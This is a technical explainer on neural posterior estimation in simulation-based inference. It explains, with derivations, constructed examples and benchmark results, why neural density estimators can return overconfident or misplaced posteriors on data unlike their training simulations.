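# Why neural density estimators give overconfident posteriors on data outside their training simulations

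## How neural posterior estimation learns from simulations

Simulation-based inference is a family of statistical methods for estimating the parameters of a computer simulation from observed data. Scientists in fields such as particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience use it when they can simulate data from parameters but cannot evaluate the probability of the data under the model. In neural posterior estimation (NPE), a widely used form, a neural network trains on many simulated data sets, each paired with the parameters that produced it. The trained network then takes a real data set and outputs a probability distribution over the parameters.

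All the training data come from the simulator. Real data sometimes look unlike anything the simulator produces, so the network has to extrapolate. It often returns a narrow posterior centered on the wrong parameter values, and the user can't tell from the output that it is wrong. The training objective and the checks that researchers run on a trained network explain much of this problem.

### Simulator, prior and posterior

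A program that runs the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model of an epidemic is a small example of a simulator. In the model, people move from susceptible to infected at an infection rate $\beta$, and from infected to recovered at a recovery rate $\eta$. The program takes the parameters $\theta = (\beta, \eta)$ and returns a series $x$ of daily case counts. The version in *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) lets the infection rate vary at random over time, so two runs with the same parameters give different epidemics.

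The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which rates an epidemiologist finds plausible before seeing any counts. The likelihood $p(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability density of the counts $x$ if the rates were $\theta$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over rates once the counts are in:

$$p(\theta \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

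The simulator and the prior together form the assumed model. The exact posterior is the one Bayes' rule gives under that model, whether or not the model describes the real epidemic. The denominator in Bayes' rule, $p(x)$, is the prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of data sets produced by drawing parameters from the prior and running the simulator on them.

For most simulators, nobody can compute the likelihood, because it sums the probabilities of every random path that leads to the same output. But running the program is easy, and each run is a draw from the likelihood. Before inference, analysts tend to reduce the data to a short vector of summary statistics, such as the total number of cases or the correlation between one day's count and the next. The posterior then conditions on those numbers instead of the whole series.

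Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is the older method for inferring parameters without evaluating the likelihood. It draws a parameter value from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps the value if the simulated summaries lie within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the observed ones. The kept values approximate the posterior. A smaller tolerance improves the approximation but leaves fewer values. In an illustration in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026), ABC kept 30 of 2,000 simulations. It rejects even more when the summary vectors are long. However, every simulation that ABC keeps resembles the observation, and if none fall within a fixed tolerance, ABC produces no posterior.

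### The training objective

Papamakarios and Murray (2016), in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*, proposed to learn the posterior directly and to use every simulation. Write $q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$ for the distribution that a network with weights $\phi$ returns for the data $x$; this is the neural posterior. Training draws pairs $(\theta, x)$ from the assumed model and minimises

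$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta, x)}\big[-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\big],$$

in practice an average over a finite set of pairs. Each step raises the density that the network assigns to the parameters behind a given data set. A density has to integrate to one, so it falls elsewhere.

No one ever shows the network a posterior, yet this loss leads to one. The argument uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another that is zero only when the two coincide. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the neural one, averaged over simulated data sets, is

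$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\theta \mid x)\,\|\,q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid x)}\big[\log p(\theta \mid x) - \log q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\big].$$

Since $p(x)\,p(\theta \mid x) = p(\theta, x)$, the two nested averages collapse into one average over simulated pairs. The second term is then the loss itself, and rearranging gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\theta \mid x)\,\|\,q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\big] + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta, x)}\big[-\log p(\theta \mid x)\big].$$

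The constant $C$ depends on the assumed model, not the weights, so lowering the loss lowers the average divergence. A flexible enough network trained on unlimited simulations reaches the exact posterior for essentially every data set the assumed model can produce. $C$ is usually unknown, so the loss does not show how much divergence remains.

The training loss is averaged only over $p(x)$, the prior predictive distribution. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, treat this as a substitute for the ideal objective, which would average over the distribution of real data. That distribution is unknown and too thinly sampled to train on, so NPE uses the simulated one. Where $p(x)$ is zero, the network's output doesn't affect the loss, so a sharply peaked posterior and a flat one score equally well. Where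 $p(x)$ is tiny, the training set may contain no examples. A region that holds a millionth of the simulated probability, for instance, will most likely contribute none to a training set of 10,000. Dax and colleagues point out that other ways of weighting the data sets would in theory lead to the same optimum, provided they give some weight to all the same data sets, but in practice the weighting determines where the network is accurate.

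### Networks and variants

The network has to output a whole distribution, often one with an irregular shape. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, use a simulated ball throw in which a distance of 13 metres fits a low angle or a high one but nothing in between. A single Gaussian covering both angles would also give density to the impossible angles between them. Papamakarios and Murray used a mixture density network, which represents the posterior as a weighted sum of Gaussians and outputs their weights, means and covariances. Most later work uses normalising flows. A flow passes a simple distribution through a chain of transformations that depend on $x$ and are invertible, which keeps the density computable. With either method, the loss becomes very large if the network gives almost no density to parameters that produced the data, so training favours distributions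 that cover all the plausible values, but only for simulated data.

A summary network $h_\psi$ usually compresses raw data, such as images or long time series, to a vector of fixed length. This network and the density estimator $q_\phi$ are trained jointly on the loss $-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid h_\psi(x))$, so $h_\psi$ learns whichever features help predict the parameters in the simulations.

Two relatives of NPE learn a different function from the same simulated pairs. Neural likelihood estimation (NLE) learns $q(x \mid \theta)$, an approximation to the likelihood. The user inserts the observed data, multiplies by the prior, and draws samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an algorithm that explores a distribution by a guided random walk. Neural ratio estimation (NRE) trains a classifier to tell genuine pairs $(\theta, x)$ from shuffled ones in which the parameters belong to some other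 data set. If $d$ is the ideal classifier's probability that a pair is genuine, then

$$\frac{d}{1-d} = \frac{p(\theta, x)}{p(\theta)\,p(x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)}{p(x)},$$

and this likelihood-to-evidence ratio times the prior is the posterior.

NPE trained on the whole prior predictive distribution is amortised, meaning that after one round of training, each new data set requires only a single pass through the network. Deistler and colleagues trained on 1,000 simulated throws and then obtained posteriors for three different distances without further simulation. Sequential training uses fewer simulations but targets a single observation, so the network cannot be reused in this way. Each round draws parameters from a proposal $\tilde{p}(\theta)$ based on the previous round's posterior, and the original scheme multiplies the estimated posterior by $p(\theta)/\tilde{p}(\theta)$ to restore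 the intended prior. On a toy problem, Papamakarios and Murray needed 10,000 simulations for the amortised network and 1,800 for the sequential one, which was accurate only near the observed value.

### Checks on simulated data

Researchers test a trained network mainly by its coverage. A 95% highest-density region is the smallest region of parameter space that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Writing $\Theta_q(x, 1-\alpha)$ for the region of level $1-\alpha$ that the network gives for $x$, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, define expected coverage as

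$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta, x)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\theta \in \Theta_q(x, 1-\alpha)\}\big],$$

the share of simulated data sets whose region contains the parameters that generated them. A network is overconfident if this share falls below the stated level and conservative if it lies above. Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, give an example from metallurgy, where the parameter is the rate at which tiny impurities occur in steel. With 1,000 observations per data set and only 1,000 training simulations, the 80% intervals contained the true rate 97% of the time. With a million simulations they contained it 80% of the time.

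Hermans and colleagues argue that wrongly excluding the true value is worse than failing to exclude a false one, because the first error can send research in the wrong direction while the second only leaves a question open. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) takes the same view. Even on simulated data, a coverage test doesn't detect every failure, since a network that ignores its input and always returns the prior passes perfectly.

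*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced simulation-based calibration, which gives more detail. For each simulated data set, the tester draws $L$ samples from the computed posterior and counts how many fall below the true parameter. If the posteriors are exact, this count, called the rank, is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $L$. If they are too narrow, the ranks pile up at both ends and their histogram is ∪-shaped. Posteriors that are too wide produce a ∩ shape, and biased ones produce a slope.

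Both checks average over $p(\theta, x)$, as the loss does. If the observed case counts lie where the prior predictive distribution has no mass, replacing the network's posterior there with a spike at an arbitrary infection rate would not change the training loss, the loss on held-out simulations, the expected coverage or the rank histogram. A network can therefore score perfectly on all of these measures and still return any posterior at all for such data. Talts and colleagues state that their procedure tests the computation and does not show that the model can capture the truth. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022) make the same point about calibration tests for neural estimators in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*. A failed test is evidence against the inference procedure, but it does not test the simulator.

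### What it means for the model to be wrong

In a real epidemic, some weekend cases may be recorded late. Ward and colleagues designed a test case in which weekend counts drop by 5% and Monday counts rise by 10%, but the SIR simulator doesn't model weekend effects. The difference between the assumed model and the process that produced the real data is called the simulation gap. Researchers use three definitions of when this gap makes a model misspecified.

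Under the oldest definition, a model is misspecified if no parameter value reproduces the true distribution of the data, that is, if $p^*(x) \neq p(x \mid \theta)$ for every $\theta$. The epidemic model is misspecified in this sense when reports arrive late, because no pair of infection and recovery rates generates the weekly cycle in those reports.

Schmitt and colleagues argue that this leaves out the prior, which shapes the training data as much as the simulator does. If the real disease spreads far faster than the prior allows for, even a flawless simulator produces a training set with hardly any epidemics like it. Their definition compares the whole prior predictive distribution with the real one, and calls the model misspecified when a divergence between $p(x)$ and $p^*(x)$ reaches a chosen threshold. They measure the divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based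 distance that they can estimate from samples. This definition comes closest to what matters for a network, but it would also count real data that occupy one small corner of the simulated range as a mismatch, although the network then does not need to extrapolate.

A third definition looks only at summary statistics. Let $b(\theta)$ be the expected summaries under the simulator and $b_\star$ the expected summaries of the real process. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, call a model incompatible if

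$$\inf_{\theta} d\big(b_\star, b(\theta)\big) > 0,$$

that is, if no parameter value brings the two together under a distance $d$. Compatibility depends on the choice of summaries. An analyst who reduced the epidemic to its total size and the date of its peak could probably find rates that match both. Adding the autocorrelation of the daily counts makes the model incompatible, because the late reports leave a trace there that the simulator cannot reproduce.

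Out-of-simulation data, a narrower category than any of these, are observed data sets that fall where the prior predictive distribution has little or no mass. A wrong model can still generate data that look like the real data. The network may then approximate that model's exact posterior well, and the remaining error comes from the model. In rare cases, a correct model produces a data set unlike any in the training set.

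When no parameter value reproduces the true data distribution, the pseudo-true parameter is the value that brings the model closest to it. In ordinary Bayesian inference, "closest" means the smallest KL divergence from the true data distribution to the model's, and under regularity conditions the exact posterior concentrates around that value as data accumulate. ABC instead concentrates around the value that minimises $d(b_\star, b(\theta))$, so its target depends on the summaries and the distance. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a one-parameter time-series model whose expected summaries, a variance and an autocovariance, are $(1+\theta^2, \theta)$, while the real process gives about $(0.0007, 0)$. The model's variance cannot fall below 1, and under Euclidean distance the nearest match is $\theta = 0$. A modeller would also find this value sensible because the real series has no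 autocovariance.

### When the neural posterior is provably accurate

Frazier and colleagues proved the first general accuracy results for NPE, and compatibility is among their conditions. For a data set of $n$ observations, they assume that

- the observed summaries settle around a fixed value $b_0$ as $n$ grows, with well-behaved tails, and the simulated summaries settle around $b(\theta)$;
- some parameter value $\theta_0$ reproduces $b_0$, and near $\theta_0$ the simulator produces summaries like the real ones with comparable density;
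- the prior puts enough mass near $\theta_0$;
- the KL divergence from the exact to the neural posterior, evaluated at $b_0$, shrinks towards zero as the number of training simulations $N$ grows;
- both posteriors change smoothly as the summaries change.

The neural posterior then concentrates on parameter values that reproduce the observed summaries. If the exact posterior also approaches a correctly calibrated Gaussian, and the network's error shrinks fast enough, the neural posterior approaches the same Gaussian.

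Frazier and colleagues estimate that NPE needs roughly 178,000 simulations for a problem with five parameters, ten summaries, 1,000 observations and a fairly smooth posterior. Users often run about 10,000. The requirement could be even higher, because the estimate assumes that the network learns at the best rate any density estimator could achieve, and they knew of no proof that neural networks or flows reach that rate.

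The condition on the KL divergence depends on compatibility. If no parameter value yields summaries near $b_0$, the training set contains no examples there however large $N$ becomes, and Frazier and colleagues see no reason to expect a useful approximation. Kelly and colleagues found in 2025 that neural estimators lacked the kind of theory that ABC has for this case, so there is no theorem identifying a pseudo-true parameter around which the neural posterior should concentrate. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesFlow 2* that a converged MCMC sampler with a known likelihood returns the exact posterior of the assumed model even when that model describes reality badly, whereas a network's output can deviate from that posterior.

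## How the estimator extrapolates, and why the result can look certain

When an observation is unlike any training simulation, the network's output, including the width of the posterior, depends on how the functions fitted in training extend beyond the data. The network learns to return a wider posterior where similar data came from more varied parameters. The width doesn't depend on how many similar simulations there were, so it won't necessarily grow where there were none.

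The same thing happens in ordinary regression. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares four ways of putting error bars on a fitted curve. The choice of method makes little difference inside the interval that holds the training data, but outside it the curves and error bars follow each method's built-in assumptions and differ visibly.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes how a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, the network's output is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. An input that moves away from the origin in a fixed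 direction eventually stays within one region, where every output changes at a constant rate with distance.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a ReLU network's predictions often become nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range. They trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variance in every case. They also proved that the slope along any direction approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks as one over the distance. The proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with squared loss, but their experiments showed the same pattern at other depths and widths. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

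Smooth activation functions need separate study. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a network that used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and found that it diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit becomes linear on one side and goes to zero on the other.

Straight lines have an odd effect on a posterior. Suppose the network returns a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $w$. A standard deviation has to be positive, so designers usually make the network output $\log w$. If an observation moves a distance $t$ beyond the point where both outputs become affine, then

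$$m(t) = m_0 + b\,t, \qquad \log w(t) = \log w_0 + a\,t, \qquad w(t) = w_0\,e^{a t}.$$

The mean changes at a constant rate, but the width grows or shrinks exponentially. If $a$ is negative, the width shrinks, and an error in the mean soon amounts to many reported standard deviations. Some implementations limit how far the width can change. *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling* (Sun, Fang and Nicholls, 2026) clips the logarithm of the scale to between −7 and 5, which still lets the scale fall to about 0.001.

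### A toy problem with one unfamiliar summary

*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) demonstrates the failure on a problem with a known exact posterior. The single parameter $\theta$ has the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, 5^2)$. The simulator draws 100 values from $\mathcal{N}(\theta, 1)$ and returns their mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$. Cannon et al. imitated a wrong model by adding Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ to each of the 100 values in the observation before computing the summaries. The training simulations contained no such noise.

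Under the assumed model, $s$ carries no information about $\theta$. The mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian sample are independent, and the distribution of $s$ is the same for every $\theta$. The exact posterior therefore ignores $s$:

$$p(\theta \mid \bar{x}, s) = \mathcal{N}\big(0.9996\,\bar{x},\; 0.1^2\big).$$

The added noise hardly changes $\bar{x}$, which stays well inside the wide range that the prior covers, but it raises $s$. In the simulations, $s$ averages about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Noise of scale 1 raises the observed value to about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, 6 standard deviations above the simulated average, and noise of scale 2 raises it to about $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, 17 standard deviations above. Even a training set of 100,000 simulations will almost certainly contain no value as high as 1.41.

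Without added noise, NPE, NLE and NRE all came close to the exact posterior. Accuracy fell sharply as the noise grew. At noise scale 2, all three were badly wrong, each in a different way, and NPE and NLE covered entirely separate ranges of $\theta$. Retraining with a different random seed always led to a similar loss of accuracy, but Cannon and colleagues could not predict how any one network would go wrong. A user therefore can't measure the error once and subtract it afterwards. Sequential training can make the error worse, because a wrong posterior from one round determines where the next round simulates.

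The irrelevant summary, $s$, seems to be the cause. Cannon and colleagues found that all the estimators did better with the 100 raw values than with the two summaries, and they suggest that $s$ acts as noise alongside the one summary that matters.

In theory, the exact posterior should be easy to extrapolate, because its mean is linear in the summaries, its log width is constant, and ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions. But the guarantee that Xu and colleagues proved requires training inputs in every direction from the origin, and their networks did badly when one input was constant throughout training, as $s$ nearly is here. Analysts often standardise the summaries by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which spreads the training inputs in all directions again. However, the observation then lies 17 units from the origin, where any small error in a slope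 is multiplied by 17.

### How small an error is enough

A constructed example shows how little has to go wrong. The figures come from a calculation, not from a trained network. Write $\delta = s - 1$, and suppose that a Gaussian head for the toy problem has learned

$$m = \bar{x} + 0.2\,\delta, \qquad \log w = \log 0.1 - \delta.$$

Both slopes should be zero. (The tiny difference between $\bar{x}$ and $0.9996\,\bar{x}$ is ignored here.) The KL divergence from the exact posterior to this head is

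$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta) = -\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{2\delta}\big(1 + 4\delta^2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 3\delta^2.$$

In training, $\delta^2$ averages about 0.005, so the two wrong slopes add only about 0.015 nats (units of log loss with natural logarithms) to the loss. That is less than the roughly 0.022 nats by which chance moves the average loss on 1,000 held-out simulations. The 95% intervals would contain the true parameter in about 94.6% of simulations, a shortfall too small for an ordinary coverage test to detect.

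At $s = 2.24$ the same head outputs a standard deviation of 0.029, less than a third of the exact posterior's. Its mean is off by about 0.25, or 8.5 of its own standard deviations. The user gets a narrow posterior that gives almost no probability to the values that are most probable under the exact posterior.

If the slope of the log width is changed from −1 to +1, the training loss and the coverage stay practically the same, but the reported width at 2.24 becomes 0.34, more than three times too wide. The error in the mean is now less than one reported standard deviation. The training data provide no basis for choosing between these two heads.

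These slopes are plausible for a neural network because its output can bend. Suppose the head is exactly right up to $s = 1.2$ and has the wrong slopes only beyond that point. About a quarter of one percent of the simulations lie there, most of them just past the bend. With 10,000 simulations, the head can then learn the slope of the log width only to within roughly 5 and the slope of the mean to within roughly 0.6, so values of −1 and 0.2 are well within the noise. They would be too large to be realistic for a head that can only fit straight lines, which would learn the two slopes to within about 0.1 and 0.014 from the same simulations and extrapolate quite well.

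| Constructed head | Added training loss (nats) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Width at $s = 2.24$ | Error of the mean, in reported widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0 | 95.0% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Log-width slope −1 | 0.015 | 94.6% | 0.029 | 8.5 |
| Log-width slope +1 | 0.015 | 94.6% | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Log-width slope −1, only beyond $s = 1.2$ | below 0.00001 | 95.0% | 0.035 | 5.8 |

The same flexibility that lets a network fit irregular posteriors inside the training range leaves it poorly determined at the edge. Adding simulations helps slowly, because most of them fall in the middle of the range.

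Extrapolation can therefore produce posteriors that are too wide as well as too narrow, and experiments have found both. Sun and colleagues trained networks on data sets of 5 to 20 observations and applied them to sets of up to 100, where a correct posterior would be much narrower. In a test on human genome data, they estimated a mutation rate and a population growth rate. The posterior from a network with a Gaussian head barely narrowed as the number of observations grew. The posterior from a network with a more flexible spline head did narrow, but around a lower growth rate than the one that fits the full data. Both networks had the same training objective and simulation budget.

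They also tested a version whose formula makes the width shrink at the theoretically correct rate. The network still had to learn the center, and on all six benchmark problems the center's error, measured in widths of the correct posterior, grew with the size of the data set. A posterior with a sensible width is still overconfident if its center is far enough off. To prevent this, the width has to grow at least as fast as the center's error, and the loss doesn't enforce this where there are no simulations.

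### Why neural likelihoods fail differently

When no parameter value can reproduce the observation, it lies in the far tail of every density NLE has learned. The posterior then depends on ratios between tiny numbers. According to *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference*, sequential NLE can give overconfident posteriors around inaccurate values in this situation.

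Another constructed calculation on the toy problem shows how. Suppose the learned density of $s$ is Gaussian with the right mean. Its width should be 0.07 for every $\theta$, but the fitted width is 10% larger at a value $\theta_B$ than at a value $\theta_A$. If the observed $s$ lies 10 widths from the mean at $\theta_A$, the difference in log density is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[10^2 - \left(\tfrac{10}{1.1}\right)^2\right] - \log 1.1 \approx 8.6,$$

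which gives odds of about 5,300 to 1 in favor of $\theta_B$. The exact likelihood would give even odds, since $s$ says nothing about $\theta$. For a simulated $s$ only one width from the mean, the odds would also be even to within one percent. That is why training barely corrects the error: a width that is 10% too large costs less than 0.01 nats.

At 17 widths, the distance in the toy problem with noise of scale 2, the 10% difference in fitted width changes the log-likelihood by about 26 nats. The likelihood of $\bar{x}$ still pulls the posterior towards the right value, but shifting $\theta$ by $k$ exact standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by only $k^2/2$ nats, so a gain of 26 nats is enough for a shift of about seven. A 1% difference in fitted width changes the log-likelihood by about 3 nats, enough for a shift of more than two. The posterior moves towards whichever parameter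 value happens to have the largest fitted width, and it can be narrow there because the tail magnifies small differences. This would explain why NLE and NPE can end up in separate ranges of $\theta$, as they make different fitting errors and extrapolate them differently.

In other models the spread of the summaries really does vary with the parameter, and NLE can then go wrong without any fitting error of this sort. One example is the time-series model of Kelly and colleagues, in which no parameter value can reproduce the nearly zero variance of the observed series. At $\theta = 0$, the sensible answer, simulated series of 100 points have a variance of about 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the observation lies 7 standard deviations away. At $\theta = 1$ the average variance is 2, twice as far from the observation, but the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the distance is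 less than 6 standard deviations. Because a nearly Gaussian likelihood depends on distance in standard deviations, it can be higher at $\theta = 1$, even though that is the worse value.

Kelly and colleagues found that the NLE posterior concentrated at the boundary of the allowed range, while NPE performed well. Both methods failed in Cannon and colleagues' toy problem. Kelly and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict how either method will behave on a misspecified model.

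### Flows, summary networks and classifiers

Most estimators in use are more complex than a Gaussian head, and their architecture affects how they extrapolate. In an affine flow, each step shifts and rescales the parameters by amounts that a network computes from the data. With a single parameter, as in the toy problem, these steps combine into one shift and one rescaling, so the flow is equivalent to a Gaussian head and, with ReLU layers, has the same exponential width. With several parameters, the density can have a more complicated shape, but each step still rescales by an exponential factor.

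The default NPE in sbi, a widely used software package, is an affine flow with five steps. *Reliable Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (2025) reports that its layers use tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. Far from the training data, tanh units reach their limits and the network's outputs stop changing. The posterior width therefore can't shrink forever, but its final value depends arbitrarily on the weights. Saturation can also hide useful information. In the toy problem, a standardised $s$ of 17 can push a unit to its limit, so it stops responding to $\bar{x}$, the summary that matters. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated well only when the function to be learned was itself similar to tanh.

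For NPE and NLE, Cannon and colleagues used neural spline flows, which pass each parameter through a rising curve made of short segments called bins. The network computes a score for each bin, and a softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one and set the bin sizes. If the scores follow straight lines, the bin with the highest score eventually gets nearly all of the total. Hein and colleagues proved this for ReLU classifiers, whose confidence in a single class tends to 100% along almost every direction. In a spline flow, one bin can end up with almost all the probability but only a sliver of the parameter range, which produces a spike. Software usually sets a minimum bin size, so the spike has a finite width. Splines therefore have the same problem as affine flows, though it arises in a different way. Cannon and colleagues saw no qualitative change when they tried other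 transforms and network sizes.

A summary network can also map a very strange data set to an ordinary-looking summary vector, if its outputs saturate or if it responds only to features that mattered in the simulations. The density estimator then returns the posterior for a data set typical of the simulations, with a typical width, and doesn't extrapolate. This helps if the network has dropped an irrelevant feature. In the toy problem, a summary network trained on the raw values doesn't need their spread, and one that ignored it completely would return the right answer. But if the strange feature distorts the summaries that matter, the posterior will be wrong and still look normal.

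The classifiers in NRE behave differently again. The theorem of Hein and colleagues implies that far from the data, a ReLU classifier typically becomes almost certain whether a pair $(\theta, x)$ is genuine or shuffled. One might expect the posterior to become extremely sharp as a result, but this doesn't follow. For a fixed $\theta$, the logarithm of the learned ratio eventually takes the form

$$\log r(\theta, x_t) = \alpha(\theta) + \beta\,t,$$

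where $t$ is the distance that the data have moved along a straight line. The slope $\beta$ has to be the same for every $\theta$. A ReLU network has a maximum steepness $L$, so its outputs at $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ can never differ by more than $L\,|\theta_A - \theta_B|$, however far away the data are. With different slopes, the difference would grow without limit. A factor $e^{\beta t}$ that is common to all parameter values cancels when the posterior is normalised, and what remains is a fixed shape.

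An NRE posterior based on a ReLU classifier therefore stops sharpening beyond some distance from the simulations, whereas the width of a Gaussian head can keep shrinking. The NRE posterior's shape is then fixed, but it can still be narrow and in the wrong place. Near the simulations of the toy problem, the exact log ratio drops by 50 nats when $\theta$ moves one unit away from $\bar{x}$, so a good classifier has to be steep. In the published example, NRE was highly inaccurate, like the other methods, though in repeated tests on this problem it performed best at high noise.

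### Drift towards the best constant

Some evidence suggests otherwise. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less familiar, predictions often drift towards a constant close to the optimal constant solution, which is the best prediction for a network that has to ignore its input. They tested image and text models on eight data sets with three loss functions. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small classifier to tell the new data from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the predictions came to the optimal constant. Some of their models returned a Gaussian mean and standard deviation, much like the head in the constructed example. In the experiments on rotated digits and noisy photographs, the predicted variance rose as the inputs became less familiar.

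This would be very desirable for NPE. Among distributions $q$ that do not depend on the data, the prior minimises the average of $-\log q(\theta)$ over the training parameters. An estimator that reverted to the prior would in effect indicate that it had extracted no information from the observation. In the toy problem, the estimated posterior would have a width of 5, fifty times that of the exact posterior.

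Kang and colleagues explain the drift by what happens in the later layers. A trained network's weight matrices respond mainly to the few directions in which the features of the training data lie. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that line up poorly with these directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's constant terms, which are close to the optimal constant. They proved a version of this for simplified deep ReLU networks. They also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network, and they don't yet know which kinds of unfamiliar data cause the drift.

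This doesn't contradict the results on straight lines, because the inputs are different. Hein and colleagues consider inputs that grow without limit, and note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Kang and colleagues rotate images, add noise to them or change their style, and their proof assumes inputs of bounded size. The toy problem has only two inputs, one of which is 17 times its usual size after standardisation. The signal entering the network gets stronger, so there is little reason to expect a return to the prior. Hand-picked summaries of real data can easily behave the same way, since a summary such as a variance has no upper limit.

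The paper by Hein and colleagues also describes radial basis function networks, which by design give each class nearly the same probability far from the training data. Each unit responds only to inputs near one training example, so far from all the examples every unit's output goes to zero. Hein and colleagues considered it an important open problem to prove something similar for neural networks.

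The drift is most plausible for an NPE network that takes in large raw data sets with a bounded range, such as images, and whose observation is strange in its texture or structure but not in the size of its values. Even then, the result depends on where the signal fades. If the outputs of a summary network average zero in training, a faded signal looks like an average data set, for which the density estimator has learned a narrow posterior. In the toy problem, standardised summaries of zero correspond to $\bar{x} = 0$ and $s = 1$, for which the correct posterior has a width of 0.1. A signal that faded before reaching the density estimator would therefore give a confident answer in the middle of the prior. The constant terms could produce something like the prior only if the signal faded later, inside the density estimator.

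Kang and colleagues did not test posterior estimators. The review *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) cites simple experiments that suggest neural inference has some built-in robustness to a wrong model, and others that suggest the opposite.

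## What controlled tests show when the data leave the training distribution

On data outside the training range, a neural posterior could widen towards the prior or tighten around a wrong value. To find out which happens, researchers simulate data, distort them in a known way, and compare the network's posterior with a reference. They found serious errors in most of these tests, though the size and direction of the errors varied.

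### A benchmark with known posteriors

Cannon and colleagues ran the first benchmark of neural estimators on misspecified models in 2022. They used three models for which an exact method of sampling the posterior exists:

- the Gaussian toy problem from the previous section, with and without its two summaries;
- a stochastic volatility model, which generates 100 market returns whose spread drifts over time;
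- a standard test problem whose five parameters set the mean and covariance of four points in a plane.

For each model they drew 50 data sets and distorted each one at five levels, from none to severe. In the first and third models, they added Gaussian noise. In the volatility model, they magnified 16 consecutive returns to imitate "Volmageddon", a day-long spike in a market volatility index in February 2018. They trained NPE, NLE and NRE networks repeatedly with different random seeds. As a baseline, they ran ABC with 100,000 simulations and kept the 1% closest to the data.

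Ordinary coverage is a poor score here, because under a wrong model even the exact posterior can miss the true parameter too often. Cannon and colleagues therefore drew the parameters from the exact posterior for each distorted data set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid x)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\theta \in \Theta_q(x, 1-\alpha)\}\big].$$

This score is the average share of the exact posterior's mass that falls inside the network's region. A perfect network scores $1-\alpha$ at any level of distortion. In the previous section's constructed example, the first wrong head's 95% interval would score about 3% at $s = 2.24$.

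| Model | NPE, NLE and NRE as distortion grows | Sharpness-aware training | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with two summaries | Less conservative and more erratic; NRE best at high noise | Large help for NPE, some harm to the others at high noise | Conservative at every level |
| Stochastic volatility | All degrade; NLE unusable | Noticeable help only for NLE, which stays unusable | Not conservative |
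| Five-parameter problem | More erratic and increasingly overconfident | Some help for NLE and NRE, none for NPE | Slightly overconfident at the highest level |

As the distortion grew, coverage fell and varied more between trained networks. On the volatility model, no method did well at every distortion level. More simulations helped on the Gaussian problem with summaries. With 1,000 training simulations, Cannon and colleagues marked NPE and NLE as unusable at three of the five levels. With 100,000, they marked neither as unusable at any level, although both were still unreliable.

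The tests covered two remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to favor weights around which the loss stays low, since such weights often generalise better. Its effect depended on the model and the estimator, as the table shows. An ensemble averages the posteriors of several networks trained with different seeds. Averaging helped in most settings, but an ensemble was sometimes less conservative than its average member.

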